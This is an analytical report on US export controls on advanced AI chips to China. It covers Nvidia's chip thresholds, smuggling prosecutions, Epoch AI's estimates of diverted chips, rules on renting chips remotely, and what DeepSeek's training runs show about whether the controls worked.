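# US AI chip export controls and smuggling as evidence on whether AI restrictions hold

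## What do the US chip controls restrict, and what would count as holding?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China through export controls. These rules require a company to get a government licence before it sells, ships or transfers a listed item to a listed country or user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Most of the chips at issue come from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI processors.

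Chips have reached Chinese users anyway, some through smugglers, some through rented data centres abroad and, in 2026, some with US permission. Both sides of the debate over a frontier AI ban, meaning a law or treaty that forbids training AI systems above a set size or capability, now cite this record. Supporters of a ban see the controls as proof that governments can control computing hardware, while sceptics see proof that hardware gets through. Both can point to real events, and much of their disagreement comes from different views of what the rules were on a given date and what would count as success.

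### Why so few companies can make the chips

Training an AI system consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers an enormous number of times. AI chips do huge numbers of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor handles only a few streams of work at a time. Only a few companies can make AI chips, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), because each chip contains billions of tiny transistors and requires some of the most sophisticated factories in the world.

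Nvidia designs its chips, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. Chipmakers print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands builds. A finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory mounted beside the processor to feed it data quickly enough. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply nearly all of this memory, and ABC News reports that it is scarce.

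Each of these stages is a chokepoint, a part of the supply chain run by so few firms that whoever controls them controls the product. US law reaches TSMC's factories through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American licensing to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that the controls also cover chipmaking equipment, including ASML's EUV machines. Ansari says governments single out computing power rather than data or algorithms because large training runs need visible buildings and a lot of electricity, sellers can refuse to supply chips, and regulators can count arithmetic operations.

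Chokepoints give a government much more power over who can make chips than over where finished chips end up. A factory for the most advanced processors takes years to build and has few possible suppliers, but a server can change hands several times after Nvidia is paid for it.

### How Nvidia designed around the thresholds

The rules sort chips by total processing performance (TPP): the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the values being calculated. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so the multiplication stops a manufacturer from changing a chip's score by quoting its speed at a different precision. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

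1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The threshold is 4,800, so the H100 exceeds it more than three times over. Nvidia's older A100, at 4,992, exceeds it only just.

The first rule, issued in October 2022, used the same product of speed and bit length, but it restricted a chip only if the chip also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The rule included link speed because developers split a large training run across thousands of chips, which must keep passing results to one another and sit idle when the links are slow. But a manufacturer could freely sell a chip that fell below either threshold. Nvidia cut the link speed of the H100 from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second, kept its 8-bit arithmetic unchanged, and sold the result in China as the H800. It had already turned the A100 into the A800 in the same way. Chinese firms bought both chips lawfully, including DeepSeek, which trained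 its best-known models on H800s.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to trigger the restriction. The rule therefore covered the H800, which has the same TPP as the H100. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) describes both the A800 and the H800 as compliant alternatives that the new rule blocked. BIS also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area, to prevent sellers from avoiding the rule by replacing one large chip with several small ones. A lighter tier of control began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with lower performance density. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, has a TPP of about 2,368.

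| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Position under the rules for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Lawful until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Lawful until April 2025, then under licence |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

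Nvidia's H20 chip has limited computing power but fast memory and fast links to other chips, so it is better suited to running finished AI models than to training new ones. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales to China by requiring an export licence. Three months later it assured Nvidia that shipments could resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August the government made the sales conditional on receiving 15 per cent of the revenue. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

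In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a much broader regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers for chip licensing and controlled the export of some model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from an international law firm, BIS formally removed most of it eighteen months later, on 19 November 2026. The replacement rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers, and also covers foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

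### The H200, and Beijing's side of the border

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the United States. The H200 computes as fast as the H100 and has more, faster memory. Before the announcement, the best chip a Chinese firm could lawfully import was the H20, which Tang and Tran (2026) put at about one-sixth of the H200's power in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank.

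BIS wrote the decision into a rule on 13 January 2026. It now reviews applications to export the H200 and comparable chips case by case, where it had previously presumed it would refuse them. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which includes the H200 but excludes Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. According to Tang and Tran, an exporter must certify that its sales will not materially delay American orders and that total shipments to China will not exceed half of equivalent shipments to users in the United States. It must also identify the eventual users and prevent unauthorised outsiders from using the chips remotely. The chips must pass through an American testing laboratory on their way from Taiwan, which lets the government collect its 25 per cent as a tariff. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the cap on shipments would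 allow just under a million H200s, more than double the number of comparable chips that China's factories were expected to make that year.

Very few H200s reached China, mainly because Beijing obstructed them. Chinese customs officers were told to block the chips in the same month as the American rule, according to the newsletter essay *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026). Jordamøn adds that in April the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. Even then, Beijing required each company to keep most of its American-licensed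 allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland, according to James (2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Beijing wanted firms to use Chinese processors where they could, especially for running models rather than training them. According to the same report, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, the latest product to fit under the American thresholds, at a combined list price above $35 billion.

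On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October but was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to another Reuters report, Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) notes that Nvidia also left such sales out of its forecast. Two days after Kress's statement, a House committee released licensing records covering December 2025 to May 2026. They show approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, with the entries marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

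These numbers are hard to reconcile. Reuters' source put the price of an eight-chip H200 server at more than 6 million yuan in late October, about three times its price a year earlier. The earlier price is about $35,000 a chip, at which $2.4 billion would buy around 70,000 chips, far fewer than 600,000. Perhaps middlemen own much of the Hong Kong stock, or Nvidia booked the sales elsewhere or in another quarter, or the sources were wrong. Whatever the explanation, the approvals, the stockpile and the deliveries should not be treated as measurements of the same quantity.

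If Chinese developers were short of H200s in 2026, that is weak evidence that American controls work, because Washington had agreed to sell the chips and Beijing was turning them away. Counting every Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre as a leak would also be a mistake, because the rules allowed some of those sales. An H800 that arrived in China in mid-2023 was a lawful purchase, but the same model arriving a year later without a licence was contraband.

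### What the controls were for

The controls were meant to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. No administration has presented them as a way to stop AI development, and American companies went on buying the same chips in ever larger numbers, with the government's encouragement. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022, three weeks before the first rule, that it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips, and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible. Morrison Foerster sees policy since then as moving consistently, "albeit in fits and starts," toward limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier AI, both military and civilian.

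Officials also stated commercial aims in 2026. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), its announcement of the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security committed to promoting American technology worldwide for legitimate commercial purposes while keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security. Tang and Tran understand the H200 policy as also meant to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. A sale to Alibaba counts as a success by that standard, even though it narrows the US lead in Sullivan's view. Tang and Tran conclude that Washington has never decided whether to cap Chinese capability, slow it down or merely shape the conditions in which it develops.

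Members of Congress tend to ask for more. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, said he wanted the door on advanced chips to China "slammed shut", locked, and the key thrown away. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, focused on who would use the chips, and said no American she had met wanted the Chinese military to have them. Hendrix (2026) published the hearing in full in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

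### Denial, delay and detection

Scott and Sullivan were applying different tests of whether a restriction holds, and a restriction can pass one while failing another. A restriction meets a standard of denial if it keeps the target from getting the item. It meets a standard of delay if the target reaches its goal later than it otherwise would have, and a standard of detection if it exposes violations, ideally early enough for someone to act on them.

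In a hypothetical case, a Chinese developer wants a cluster of 100,000 restricted chips. It could buy them in four months on an open market, but under the controls it relies on smugglers who bring in 5,000 a month, so the cluster takes twenty months. The controls failed by the standard of denial when the first smuggled chips arrived, but they still delayed the developer by sixteen months, in a field where a new generation of chips arrives every year or two. A journalist who reports that smugglers equipped an entire data centre and an official who says the controls are working could therefore both be right.

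Now suppose that domestic factories can also supply 10,000 comparable chips a month. The cluster then takes less than seven months, and the delay shrinks to less than three. Most of the benefit of the controls is gone, even though smuggling has not increased and customs enforcement has not weakened. Estimating the delay therefore requires not only a count of smuggled chips but also an estimate of what the developer would have done without the controls and what alternatives it has under them.

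Detection depends on how many of the 100,000 chips inspectors traced, and how soon. If they found 90,000 in the first year, the controls exposed the violation even though they did not prevent it. If they found 2,000, the low seizure figure might be mistaken for evidence that little smuggling took place. Ansari's criticism of the export controls is mostly about weak detection. The rules depend on someone being able to check who is using a chip after its sale, notice when it moves on through a third country, and tell when a restricted company is renting the same computing power elsewhere. Ansari judges that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

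These claims require different evidence. A single confirmed shipment refutes a claim of denial. Supporting a claim of detection requires an estimate of total smuggling that is independent of the seizures. Supporting a claim of delay requires a comparison with a world where the controls never existed, which nobody can observe.

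## How do restricted chips reach Chinese users, and how many?

Chinese users have obtained restricted computing power in three ways. Smugglers have brought in chips that Nvidia lawfully sold to buyers elsewhere (diversion). Chinese companies have rented chips in foreign data centres (remote access), which American rules largely permitted until November 2026. And Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has used processors that TSMC made in Taiwan for a different customer. Published estimates of smuggling count only diversion, so none measures all the foreign-made computing power available to Chinese developers.

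### The smuggling cases

The largest American case concerns Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, with conspiring to smuggle about $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips in servers to China. They also charged the company's general manager in Taiwan, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, and a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say the three routed the servers, which held H200 and Blackwell-generation B200 chips, through a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors also accuse them of using fabricated records, staged inspections and thousands of dummy servers, according to Converge Digest. By late March authorities had arrested Liaw and Sun, Chang was a fugitive, and prosecutors had not accused Supermicro itself of wrongdoing.

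The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers the Southeast Asian company bought. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, about a fifth of the total, all from a few weeks in April and May 2025. But it also says that most of the company's purchases went on to China, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate by a research group that tracks AI computing, assumes that between half and all of the servers got there.

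Taiwan brought the first known charges against an Nvidia employee. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people, including Supermicro staff, with illegally selling high-end servers to Chinese customers. They called a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan, surnamed Zhang, the "central figure" in a scheme involving 130 B300 servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). At the usual eight chips per server, that is about a thousand chips. Two months later, US authorities arrested the owner of a Californian technology company for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

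The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is much less clear. It began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer, and its assets grew roughly ninetyfold in 2024 to almost $3 billion. Between 2023 and November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia catalogued the company's sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Nobody has publicly accounted for the other 50,000 or so, which could be in China, in storage or with another buyer.

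Singapore began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025. Officials questioned Alice Huang, whom they identified as the chief executive at the time. They suspected her of playing down her role but concluded that they had insufficient evidence of a crime. Associated Press' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026) also reports the company's reply that it runs a lawful business and has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

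On 23 November 2026 BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, which bars exporters from supplying them without a licence. BIS will presume that it should refuse these licences. In the rule, BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny notes in *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). The Justice Department has since sent Nvidia subpoenas that McGreevy, Gibson and Spunt connect to Megaspeed in *DOJ serves Nvidia subpoenas related to alleged Chinese spy's data center company* (2026). Prosecutors are treating Nvidia as a witness, according to AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026). On 1 December Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* listed no public charges.

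### Nvidia's changing position

Nvidia used to dismiss concerns about chip smuggling. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion, and said that the newest systems weighed nearly two tons. That July the company called data centres built from smuggled products a losing proposition, because it serviced only authorised products.

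Nvidia is more careful now. On 8 November 2026 its board opened an independent investigation after reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang, but said it had "no reason to believe" national security had suffered. Huang resigned four days later after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang, and the board brought him back on 23 November, hours before the Megaspeed listing. While he was away, Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls, to which its compliance staff now report directly. In early December the company delayed its quarterly report and disclosed material weaknesses in its internal controls. It conceded that senior management had "failed to set an appropriate tone" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*). This admission concerns management and does not establish that any particular chip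 went to China.

### From known cases to a total

Court cases and news reports cover only the smuggling that somebody noticed, and trade records show even less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched customs and procurement data and found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025, plus 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought. Together they were worth about $15 million, less than 1 per cent of the value of the purchases in the Supermicro indictment. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

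Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate is the most detailed attempt to fill the gap. It covers 2024 and 2025 and adds up chips of different power in H100-equivalents (H100e), each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100.

Epoch first lists known allegations, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Two cases make up 89 per cent of that total: Supermicro, with about 141,000 H100e, and Megaspeed, with about 111,000. One is an indictment, and the other has produced no public charges. The Hao Global case, which ended in a plea deal, contributes only 1,776.

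Next Epoch discounts the list for claims that may be false or overstated. It counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips, then assumes that about 80 per cent of what remains is accurate. Finally it divides by a detection rate, the share of all diversion that has come to light, with a median of 25 per cent. Epoch runs this as a simulation, drawing thousands of random values for each uncertain input, but a rough version with midpoints fits on one line. Supermicro contributes 106,000 H100e, Megaspeed 55,000 and everyone else 30,000:

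(106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch's simulation gives a median of 530,000, with a 90 per cent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate depends most on the detection rate, which is also the input with the least evidence behind it. Epoch based the rate partly on detection rates for tax evasion, which it puts at 25 per cent, and corporate fraud, which it puts at 33 per cent. It argues that chip smuggling resembles these crimes more than it resembles drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. This argument is reasonable, but it rests on analogy. Epoch's main text gives the 90 per cent range for the rate as 10 to 80 per cent, while a footnote gives 10 to 60 per cent. In the rough calculation, a rate of 10 per cent produces about 1.5 million H100e, 60 per cent produces 255,000 and 80 per cent produces 191,000, so the discrepancy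 affects only the low end of the estimate.

### The view from the Chinese market

Epoch's second estimate starts with the people selling the chips in China. Selling them there is legal, so vendors advertise and reporters can count them. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100. Epoch multiplies the number of vendors, between 38 and 150 for 2024, by the number of chips each one sells in a year, between about 200 and 12,000. Both ranges are skewed, so their central values are below their midpoints, at about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips a year.

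For 2025, Epoch widens its range for the number of vendors to between 20 and 200, and allows for much bigger sellers from April to July, when the US government had halted sales of the H20. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips in that period, and that one reseller accounted for almost $400 million. Epoch assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such intermediaries, and scales up the total to include the rest. The resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

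Epoch then combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because it is based on specific quantities in specific cases. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The blended interval is probably too narrow. Epoch averages random draws from the two estimates, which, as it acknowledges, raises the median and tightens the range. Averaging reduces error when two estimates have unrelated errors, but both of these depend on what journalists found, and five small cases appear in both. The blended lower bound is 290,000, even though each method alone allows for considerably less. Epoch's claim that the total almost certainly exceeds 300,000 therefore seems a little too confident given its own intervals, although a figure in the hundreds of thousands looks likely.

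Two earlier estimates came out lower. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at about 140,000 chips. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended that work to 2025. Epoch sets them beside its own results, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets:

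| Estimate | CNAS (2024 only) | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | Uses CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | None | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Uses CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | None | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
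| H100e, both years | None | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch chip counts are fairly close, and much of the remaining gap comes from Epoch's assumption that smugglers carried newer models. About half of the chips it counts for 2025 are Blackwells, each equivalent to more than two H100s. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent studies, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch modelled its resale estimate on the CNAS method.

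### A third of China's computing power, 3 per cent of the world's

Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e is roughly a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and about 3 per cent of the world's, which implies totals of around 2 million H100e in China and 22 million worldwide. People who think the controls leak can accurately cite the first share, while people who think they work can just as accurately point out that about 97 per cent of the world's AI computing power was not smuggled into China.

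Both shares are poor measures of how well the controls held, because each can change when smuggling does not. If Washington had let Nvidia sell freely and China's lawful stock had grown to 6 million H100e, the same 660,000 smuggled units would be about a tenth of the Chinese total, even though the controls would be weaker. The 3 per cent figure falls whenever an American company builds another data centre.

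China has about 1.2 million H100e of lawful and home-made chips by Epoch's figures, so Epoch's uncertainty interval for smuggled chips allows them to be from a fifth to more than half of the country's total. Even a fifth is far too many for the controls to meet a standard of denial. How much the smuggled chips shortened any delay depends partly on who bought them, since 660,000 units scattered among many buyers would help a frontier developer less than the same number held by one company. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time.

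### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies can use chips without importing them by renting them in Malaysia. In April 2026, Epoch described this arrangement as generally permitted if the customer was not on a sanctions list and the use was not prohibited, and it left such rentals out of its estimate. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced Nvidia chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

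The rule that took effect on 19 November restricts large-scale renting. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. With the H100's score of 15,832, the threshold works out as:

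12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

That is about 760 H100s, a small cluster by the standards of frontier training. The limit applies to the combined capacity of data centres that share work over a network as one system. It also applies if a centre switches to Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. The US government cannot easily repossess a server in Johor, but it can threaten to block the owner from buying the next generation of chips.

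Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. According to Stan, the rule's stated reason for the new licences for five countries is "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, and the American companies exempt from those licences must file monthly reports.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's current claims about the legal status of remote access before the rule "contestable". Until a court or regulator settles the point, it would be wrong to count chips rented before November 2026 as smuggled. Rented chips are easier to find than smuggled ones because they sit in a known building with a known owner, but an inspector can't tell who is using them by counting the servers.

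### Huawei's chips from Taiwan

The third channel supplies chips for Huawei's own AI processors rather than Nvidia products. The US had barred TSMC from making advanced processors for Huawei, but in October 2024 analysts who took apart a Huawei AI processor found a TSMC-made chip inside. TSMC alerted the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese design company whose order matched the chip. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million such chips, most of which probably ended up with Huawei.

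This leak weakens the argument that chokepoints are easy to guard. The controls should be strongest at TSMC's factories, but they failed there because the company could not tell, or did not check, whom its customer was working for. CNAS counts the resulting processors with Huawei's domestically made ones, separately from smuggled chips. The November rule also addresses this problem by presuming that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre product and giving factories and packaging firms fewer ways to show otherwise when an unapproved designer places the order.

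### What BIS has to enforce the rules with

BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025 for all its work, not only AI chips. CNAS puts the export enforcement part at about $55 million, citing the agency's fiscal year 2025 budget submission to Congress. The purchases in the Supermicro indictment are 45 times that enforcement budget. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, and says enforcement funding had fallen in real terms while BIS took on the Russia sanctions and the chip rules. The White House asked for $313 million for the agency in fiscal year 2026, an increase of 64 per cent.

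The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must now also enforce a remote-access rule, which it says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. More money would not solve every enforcement problem, since prosecutors in the Supermicro case say the defendants staged inspections. CNAS recommends that chips carry software to prove they are outside China, which would reduce the reliance on in-person inspections. Public records also lag behind what officials know. Epoch notes that BIS had put a hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian buyer long before the indictment appeared, so some of the smuggling that now looks undetected may already be under investigation.

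## What do DeepSeek and China's compute shortage show about the controls' effect?

The controls were meant to limit what Chinese companies could do with AI chips, which estimates of the number smuggled don't measure. The best-known test case is DeepSeek, an AI company owned by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. Two years after the first chip rule, DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones and said its final training run cost less than $6 million.

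### The $5.6 million training run

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) says the company trained the model on 2,048 H800s, chips Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the 2022 rule. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That figure leaves out earlier research and test runs, and it is far below what a company would pay to buy and house the chips.

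The size of the run can be estimated from the model itself. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

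A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Epoch AI gives nearly the same figure, 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, from early 2023, used about six times as much.

DeepSeek's reported numbers are consistent with each other, although some commentators suspected the company had invented them. Spreading 3.3 × 10^24 operations over the 2.664 million chip-hours of the main training stage gives about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, or 17 per cent of the H800's 8-bit maximum. DeepSeek would not have needed a hidden cluster to reach that rate. However, outsiders can't verify the number of training tokens.

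The savings came from engineering. Besides using a small part of the model at a time, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and kept chips calculating while they exchanged data, which was particularly useful given the H800's slow links. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse and took 30.84 million hours on H100s, eleven times as many chip-hours as V3.

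V3 got little public attention, but R1, which DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, got a great deal. It added a second stage of training, in which the model practised problems with checkable answers and learned to reason at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced this approach four months earlier with o1. Within a week DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app on Apple's US store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of market value in a day, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Investors worried that good models might need far fewer chips than they had assumed, while policymakers worried that a Chinese company had got this close to its American rivals despite the controls.

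### Did efficiency defeat the controls?

The argument that the controls had failed was older than DeepSeek's R1. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argued that better software had made the hardware thresholds obsolete, since developers could get strong models out of chips that fell below them. They pointed to Hunyuan-Large, which the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. According to its documentation, Tencent trained the model on H20s, which Nvidia could then legally sell in China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also called the controls a failure in May 2025, though his company was losing sales because of them.

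The Tencent case shows that a weaker chip can train a good model. But while Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, it has only about 15 per cent by the measure in the US rules. A developer would need six or seven H20s to do as much arithmetic as one H100. Tencent could afford the extra chips for one model, but they would cost much more for a training run a hundred times larger.

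Better evidence for the efficiency argument comes from Epoch's capability index, which combines many tests into one score. R1, trained with an estimated 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, scored 139.3. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released a month later, scored 138.7 with about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly ninety times as much. R1 had the advantage of being a reasoning model, but the comparison still shows that a lead in computing power does not guarantee a lead in capability.

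Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a US competitor of DeepSeek, replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. He said the cost of reaching a given level of capability was already falling about fourfold a year. He put V3 a further factor of two behind the American models of a year earlier, so a run costing an eighth as much would be normal progress:

$5.6 million × 8 ≈ $45 million

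That is in line with the "few $10M's" Amodei gave as the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model at the time. He wanted tighter controls and his company stood to gain from them, but CSIS also concluded that DeepSeek's efficiency was consistent with existing trends. The surprise was that a Chinese company reached that efficiency first.

The disagreement is about whether efficiency replaces chips or makes each chip more valuable. Suppose an American company has 100,000 chips and a Chinese one has 10,000. The Chinese company finds a way to halve the computing needed for training and publishes it, as DeepSeek did with its methods. The Chinese company can now do what used to take 20,000 chips, and the American company can do what used to take 200,000, so the ratio is still ten to one. I think Amodei is right about this for a race, where the question is who is ahead. But the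 Chinese company can also reach a level of capability that it couldn't before, so efficiency undermines any restriction meant to deny it a particular capability.

### Which of DeepSeek's chips were legal?

DeepSeek's defenders and critics both tended to treat its chips as one stock, but the rules had changed several times while the company and its owner were buying. High-Flyer had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before any restriction applied. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing unnamed industry sources, later estimated the whole fleet, and CSIS reports its figures. Converting them to H100-equivalents with the scores in the US rules gives the following:

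| Chip | Reported number | H100e | When Nvidia could sell it in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,200 | Until October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 | Until April 2025, then under licence |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Never |

If the estimate is right, the H100s make up a little over a third of the fleet's computing power, and somebody must have broken the rules to get them into China. The other chips could have arrived legally. Nvidia has said that DeepSeek's advances fully complied with the controls. That is hard to reconcile with 10,000 H100s, but it is consistent with V3, whose training run needed only a fifth of the reported H800s.

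V3 therefore suggests that the first rule was badly designed and that the second came too late. It is poor evidence that smuggling defeated the controls. Former officials told CSIS that the government knew by December 2022 that the slowed-down chips would defeat the first rule's purpose, but it didn't block them until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China in that period exceeded $9 billion, including some chips with little use in AI. DeepSeek trained V3 more than a year after the H800 ban, using chips sold before it took effect.

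Amodei went further and said DeepSeek's mixed fleet of chips showed that the controls were working, because without them the fleet would have been all H100s. That is plausible for 2024. He also argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. Later evidence, including the $2.5 billion Supermicro case, suggests that they could hide several billion, at least for a while.

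DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had already said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He had an obvious reason to want the bans lifted, but his complaint is hard to reconcile with the view that efficiency had made the chips unnecessary.

### V4 and the missing hardware section

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 and supported running it on Huawei's chips. A US official alleged that DeepSeek had trained the model on Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. V4's technical report does not identify the chips used for training, although V3's report had described the training cluster in detail.

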